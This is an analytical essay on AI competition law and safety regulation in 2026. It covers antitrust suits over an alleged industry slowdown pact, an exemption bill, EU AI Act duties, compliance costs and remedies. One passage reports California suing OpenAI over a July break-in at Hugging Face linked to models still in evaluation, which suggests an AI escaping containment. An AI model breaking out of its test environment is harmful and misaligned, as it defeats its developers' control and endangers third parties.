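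By 2026 the Pentagon had alternatives close to Claude in quality, and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work before the deadline. How much protection the public lost therefore depends on whether OpenAI's safeguards are as strong as the contractual bans Anthropic wanted, and OpenAI's full contract is not public. Altman asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every supplier, which would have removed the advantage suppliers could gain by being more accommodating.

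Anthropic's critics in the government argued instead that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military decisions, and the Pentagon denied any interest in the uses that Anthropic feared. A third explanation is that officials wanted to punish a company whose politics they disliked. The contracts could help decide between these explanations. If OpenAI's limits are equivalent in practice to the ones Anthropic asked for, the limits cannot have been the real reason for the designation.

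An ordinary customer that dislikes a usage policy, such as a bank, can switch suppliers, but it cannot order other customers to leave as the Pentagon did. Still, the Pentagon gave itself up to six months to make the change, which suggests that replacing a model was difficult for it too. Consumers, meanwhile, moved toward Anthropic, and that weekend Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Consumers rarely notice a supplier's safeguards, but they could easily see a public refusal that lost Anthropic its government business.

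### From a few cases to a rate

These cases came to light because they involved famous companies, so they are a poor sample. Suppose suppliers cut off 1,000 deployers in a year, 990 for fraud or unpaid bills and 10 for competing with them. If reporters cover two cases, both involving competitors, every known cutoff will look like an attack on a rival, although only 1 percent of all cutoffs were. Public evidence can also make suppliers look better than they are. A supplier that quietly decides against a pause publishes nothing, so missed pauses that should have happened are much harder to count than actual ones.

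Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their study of past disasters. They chose these disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. The cases show how safety erodes in an organization but not how often that erosion ends in failure.

Anthropic's cut-offs show that a supplier will sometimes refuse a paying customer because of who owns it or what it builds. The February revision shows that a supplier may weaken a published pledge when it expects rivals to ignore it, and OpenAI's pauses show that a supplier will sometimes stop while its main rival continues. Estimating how often any of these happens would require suppliers to record every refusal and delayed release, with the date, the reason, the notice they gave and whether they offered the customer a way to regain access.

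## What courts, competition authorities and legislators have decided

Anthropic and OpenAI have both argued that a supplier that holds back alone loses ground. Suppliers could agree to hold back together, and in Gan's model a pace that binds everyone lowers risk far more than one company's restraint does. But such an agreement can also restrict output, because customers get better models later, and competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less.

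### When rivals agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Under the per se rule, courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it promotes it.

US antitrust law leaves little room to defend a restriction on competition by arguing that it improves safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned competitive bidding by its members and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public and looked only at the ban's effect on competition. Suppliers that jointly delayed a model probably could not defend the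 delay with evidence that the model could help someone make a pathogen, though they might be able to defend a common safety test with evidence that it helped customers compare products.

Cases from other industries give courts some reason to be suspicious of safety agreements among AI suppliers. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research program to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Four AI suppliers that agreed to devote 10 percent of their computing power to monitoring could likewise come to treat that figure as a maximum.

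### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the Northern District of California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, hope to represent other subscribers nationwide, and argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

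The complaint has no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It relies on what executives said in public:

- **12 September.** Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. He wrote that the government should mediate or at least issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed agreement the same day.
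- **14 September.** Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law.
- **15 September.** Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier.

The plaintiffs treat the remark about a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. It could equally show that Amodei wanted permission before acting.

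To win, the plaintiffs must prove that the companies made an agreement rather than merely voicing the same opinion. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behavior alone is not enough for a case to proceed. Lehane's statement is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, but the weeks of joint work could have concerned test methods, which slow nobody down. Competitors may also lobby together for regulation, and the plaintiffs do not object to that. Section 1 does not apply to a company that decides on its own to pause, as OpenAI said it did in August.

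The case had not got beyond the complaint by 3 October. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that no court had certified a class by then. The case may well fail, but even a weak case can make company lawyers cautious. If, for example, 40 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for six months, the loss would be $240 million and the triple damages $720 million. US law lets plaintiffs collect the whole sum from any one defendant.

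### The Banks and Schiff bill

Two months before the lawsuit, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would give suppliers a defense. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of risk: theft or hostile use by countries such as China and Russia, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control over an AI system, self-improvement that leads to any of these, and unauthorized access. The bill does not cover scams or bad medical advice unless they amount to one of the six.

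The bill would protect companies that exchange information and assistance about a covered risk. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, provided that the companies first notified the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the planned restrictions. In court, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any part of the action serving another purpose was insubstantial.

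These conditions restrict the motives for a delay much more tightly than its effects. The companies must notify the Justice Department of a delay but need not wait for its approval, and the department must keep the notice secret. The bill lists conduct it does not permit, including price-fixing and dividing up markets, but the list applies only to the clause on sharing information. The attorney general could stop an otherwise protected delay by showing that it was likely to increase the covered risks overall, but not by showing that it harmed competition too much. A two-year delay would therefore qualify as easily as a two-month one, even if it reduced the risk much less.

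An earlier version, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would have required notice to the Federal Trade Commission as well, which enforces federal competition law alongside the Justice Department. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, but Congress had enacted no exemption by the time of the *Buist* complaint.

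Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request to Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Investors use "moat" to mean whatever protects a company from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

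### Does safety cooperation need an exemption?

Many competition lawyers think existing law is flexible enough to allow joint safety work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have several legal routes to it. Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance. One suggested a standard-setting organization, and others wanted the Justice Department to say promptly whether it would challenge a particular plan. The Chamber, a business lobby, quotes its experts anonymously and gives no count, so its report is a collection of opinions rather than a survey.

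One objection to relying on agency guidance is that it comes slowly and protects too little. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) notes that an official opinion often takes months, and that the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which usually favors less regulation, has asked the agencies to include AI safety in any replacement. But federal guidance cannot stop private plaintiffs or states from suing, and *Buist* is a reason to take that limit seriously.

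The clearest example of lost cooperation concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. This evidence comes from an interested party, and contributors to the bill wrote the Just Security article. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025 without any exemption, so legal uncertainty has evidently not prevented all joint safety work, but it may have prevented work that involves customers or release dates.

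Supporters of an exemption cite the one Congress passed in 2015 for companies that warn each other of cyberattacks. Companies had hesitated to share such warnings, and Congress considered the exemption necessary even though federal agencies had told companies in 2014 that antitrust law was no obstacle. The 2015 law supports the bill's clause on sharing information much better than its clause on delays, because warning another company of an attack doesn't keep a product off the market. The law's future was also uncertain, because Congress had extended it only through September 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

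An earlier case also gives Ferguson's suspicion some support. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code, supposedly for fire safety. The Supreme Court let a plastic conduit maker's antitrust claim stand. A safety standard written by the leading AI suppliers could exclude newcomers in the same way.

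A slowdown is different because it lets outsiders catch up. If the three leaders stopped for three months, a follower six months behind would be only three months behind when they restarted. A pact against distillation would better protect the leaders' position. Meserole testified that the US lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12 to 18 months to between 4 and 6, partly because of distillation. Restoring the old lead would keep dangerous abilities out of open-weight models for longer. It would also give the closed suppliers perhaps three times as long to sell each new ability before an open-weight model matched it. A White House official has alleged that distillation was used to build several models, including Moonshot's Kimi, which accounts for most US spending on open-weight models.

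Opponents of coordination also argue that rivalry makes products safer. The carmakers' agreements are evidence for this, since competition would probably have produced cleaner exhaust, and so are England's hospitals after 2006. But rivalry worked in the hospitals because patients could see part of the harm and would have suffered it themselves. Most of the risks covered by the Banks and Schiff bill would fall on people who are not customers of any supplier, so buyers have little reason to punish a company for taking those risks.

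Any agreement to slow down also needs a way to detect cheating. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as expecting that it would slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same. The firms Fudenberg and Koh describe also need to observe each other, but a cartel needs the same detailed knowledge of rivals' unreleased products. An outside evaluator could reduce this problem by telling each company only whether the others had kept to the agreed limit, not what they were building or when they planned to sell it.

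### The White House Accord and Amodei's plan

The administration chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

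Oddly, the companies' deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the deadline for defining the minimum. Letting companies choose their own auditors also recreates the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed. Still, an agreement with the government is legally safer than one between rivals, and common standards could help customers compare suppliers. The Accord does not limit the speed of training.

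*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require frontier suppliers to assess risks, allow outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a supplier would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

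The objection is stronger against mandatory assessments, resident evaluators and the power to block training than against the waiting period. Assessments and evaluators cost a small supplier nearly as much as a large one, and officials could block training by a rival of a company they favored. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest because it applies only to companies that have a much stronger model, and it delays the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra thought might entrench the leader. Its effect on market shares would depend on which companies had to wait. The leader would keep the same head start in months if every company had to wait at each new level, but the head start would shrink if only the first company to reach each level had to wait.

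Congress has been slow to pass laws of this kind. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House, would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### How compliance costs change the number of suppliers

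A cost that does not depend on sales can reduce the number of suppliers a market has room for. Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q, as in the earlier examples, running a model costs nothing, and each supplier chooses how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given. With N suppliers, each earns (100/(N + 1))² before fixed costs. If training costs 300, four suppliers can survive on 400 each, but a fifth would leave everyone with 278. A regulator then adds a compliance cost for every supplier:

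| Compliance cost | Suppliers | Price | Profit per supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| 80 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 120 | 3 | 25 | 205 |

A rule costing 80 hurts every supplier but drives none out. A rule costing 120 drives one supplier out and leaves the other three with twice the profit they had before regulation. A leading supplier may therefore favor an expensive rule over a cheap one, so the regulator cannot infer from a company's support or opposition whether a rule is good for safety.

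In practice suppliers differ, and the smallest would leave the market first. Proskauer, a law firm, expects that companies unable to pay for interpretability research, the study of how a model arrives at its answers, may be at a disadvantage with customers and regulators. Legislators can limit this effect by exempting smaller companies. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, places its most extensive duties on suppliers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A revenue threshold protects competition well but is a poor measure of danger, since a new company with hardly any sales may train a very capable model. A threshold based on tested abilities would be better for safety if regulators could measure them reliably.

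### Cloud partnerships and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Authorities have investigated the ties between cloud companies and suppliers but have not undone any of the main ones. The CMA closed its reviews of Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024 and of Microsoft's with OpenAI in March 2025. In each case it concluded that it had no power to investigate further because the deal did not count as a merger under British law. It found, for example, that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI's policies since 2019 but had never gained control of the company. The CMA therefore made almost no findings on whether the deals harm competition.

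The FTC studied the same three partnerships and published a staff report in January 2025. According to the report, the suppliers had to spend the investments largely on their investors' clouds, and the investors received rights to be consulted or to share revenue, along with access to confidential technical information. The staff worried that such terms could make it harder for a supplier to change clouds and for rivals to get computing power. The report led to no order against the companies.

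Customers have not had much success either. In *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), ChatGPT users alleged that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI harmed competition. A federal judge dismissed the antitrust claim over Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power but refused to send the dispute to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. *Buist* alleges an agreement between competitors rather than between a supplier and its cloud provider, so this ruling does not decide it.

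A supplier with an exclusive cloud contract cannot buy computing power elsewhere, so it may have to choose between serving customers and testing its next model. But a cloud company that has invested billions in a supplier loses money if the supplier has a serious accident, and it may use its influence to prevent one. Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect on safety is larger, because the authorities examined control and access but not safety spending.

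Competition authorities have also opened reviews of Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. Nvidia designs most of the chips for training and running large models, so the deal joins two successive stages of supply. Nvidia gains from good free models because people need chips to run them, which gives it a reason to keep the platform open. It also has a reason to make models run less well on competitors' chips. For example, if poor support for those chips cost the platform $1 million in lost business and Nvidia made $20,000 on each chip, Nvidia would need to sell only 51 more chips to more than make up the loss.

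A commitment to support all chips equally would address that danger, and an authority could check compliance by running the same model on different hardware. A large owner might improve safety by scanning uploaded models for malicious code or removing those built for fraud, but the benefit would be modest for models that people could easily publish elsewhere.

US officials disagree about how closely to watch these markets. Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in 2025 that it was legitimate to investigate conduct that cuts rivals off from key inputs and distribution, as Godoy reported. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch of the White House said that concentration did not seem to be a problem, pointing to at least five frontier companies that kept overtaking each other, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*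 (2026). Menlo's spending figures show that a market with five companies can still be concentrated, and frequent overtaking also means that the companies are racing each other.

### Dividing duties between supplier and deployer

The EU AI Act gives duties to firms at each stage of the chain. Its vocabulary differs from the usage here. The Act calls the maker of a product a provider, and reserves "deployer" for the business that uses the product. Hiring software built on a foundation model shows the division:

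| Firm | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the model | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, publish a summary of the training data, follow copyright law | August 2025 |
| Supplier of a model with "systemic risk" | Also test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights | August 2025 |
| Maker of the hiring software | Manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible | December 2027 |
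| Employer that uses it | Follow the instructions, assign someone to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months | December 2027 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine model suppliers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a supplier with €40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

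A deployer that fine-tunes a model can legally become a supplier, but under the Commission's guidelines this generally happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Hardly any maker of hiring software will use that much, so nearly all the duties for the model itself stay with a few large suppliers, which are best able to meet them.

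European legislators postponed the duties for products like hiring software from August 2026 to December 2027. For now, the law therefore sets minimum requirements for suppliers but requires little of the firms that build on their models. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the reverse arrangement, with minimum requirements only for the firms that build on the models, can backfire. The current law still leaves a gap, because a supplier can't test every use that thousands of customers will find for its model.

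The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. In the earlier example, patients won $2 million from the app maker, whose contract limited its own claim against the model supplier to $60,000. Under the directive, patients injured in the EU could claim in full from the supplier if they could show that its model was defective. The directive does not compensate businesses, and it covers injury and damaged property but not savings lost to a scam.

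California's suit against OpenAI concerns a harm that these rules barely cover. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over the break-in that July at another company, Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026). OpenAI's models were still being evaluated, so there was no product or customer, and no deployer to share the blame.

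Market pressure is especially weak before release, because customers never see most of what happens in a supplier's tests. A judgment against OpenAI would give every supplier a reason to spend more on containment. OpenAI can argue that nobody could have foreseen how its models would behave, and the court will have to decide what a careful supplier would have done in July 2026. OpenAI cannot easily blame the models themselves, because since January 2026 California law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Liability of this kind also burdens small suppliers less than an annual audit does, because a supplier that has no accidents pays no damages, though it may still have to pay for insurance.

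### Which remedies help both competition and safety?

Authorities and courts have five main remedies, and several of them help one goal at the expense of the other.

| Remedy | Likely effect on concentration | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Interoperability: common formats for prompts, logs and fine-tuning data | Lower, because switching costs fall | Better where buyers can recognize safety; lax suppliers can also gain customers |
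| Access duty: a supplier must serve competing deployers | Lower among deployers; little change among suppliers | Worse if it forces a supplier to serve dangerous customers |
| Separation: suppliers may not own applications or clouds | Lower across the chain | Uncertain; removes a motive for foreclosure but also a stake in the final product |
| Liability: suppliers pay for harm | Slightly higher if small firms cannot get insurance | Better for harm to outsiders, except for catastrophes that nobody could pay for |
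| Audits: outsiders check safety work | Higher without an exemption for small firms | Better if the auditor is independent and knows what to measure |

The best-known successful remedy was a duty to give other companies access to technology. The law firm Mintz (2025) recounts Slater's example of a 1956 settlement that required AT&T to license its patents broadly, including those on the transistor, and helped new electronics companies grow. More recently, a US judge ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, including AI companies, but declined to make it sell Chrome. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp.

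A transistor patent is a poor guide to regulating access to a model that can break into computers. A strict duty to serve everyone would have forbidden the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. An access duty for models therefore needs a safety exception, but suppliers will be tempted to stretch it. Slater warned that monopolists may use privacy as a pretext for refusing interoperability (Vasant, 2025, *US DOJ's Slater warns against regulating AI, says antitrust is better tool*), and they could use safety just as easily. To limit this, an authority could require a supplier to apply the same written test to its own applications and its competitors', and to restore a customer's access once an independent audit found that the customer had passed.

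Separation looks like the riskiest option. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* cautions that breakups, interoperability mandates and data-sharing rules may have unintended consequences for national security. The effect on safety depends largely on what an authority separates. Separating a supplier from its applications would remove its incentive to hamper rival deployers, and could raise or lower safety spending. Splitting one frontier supplier into two would leave each with fewer resources and add a competitor, which raises the danger in the fixed-pool race model.

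Interoperability costs much less and is easier to reverse. It mainly helps reduce the ordinary errors that a deployer's own customers notice, and only where deployers can compare suppliers. Free data transfers alone would probably achieve little, as with the cloud. For scams and break-ins, liability is the better tool because it gives the supplier a reason to protect people who never bought anything from it. Neither interoperability nor liability would do much about a catastrophe. The remaining options for that are audits, limits on release and perhaps an agreed pace of development. These measures are also the most likely to favor large suppliers or to need an exemption from competition law.
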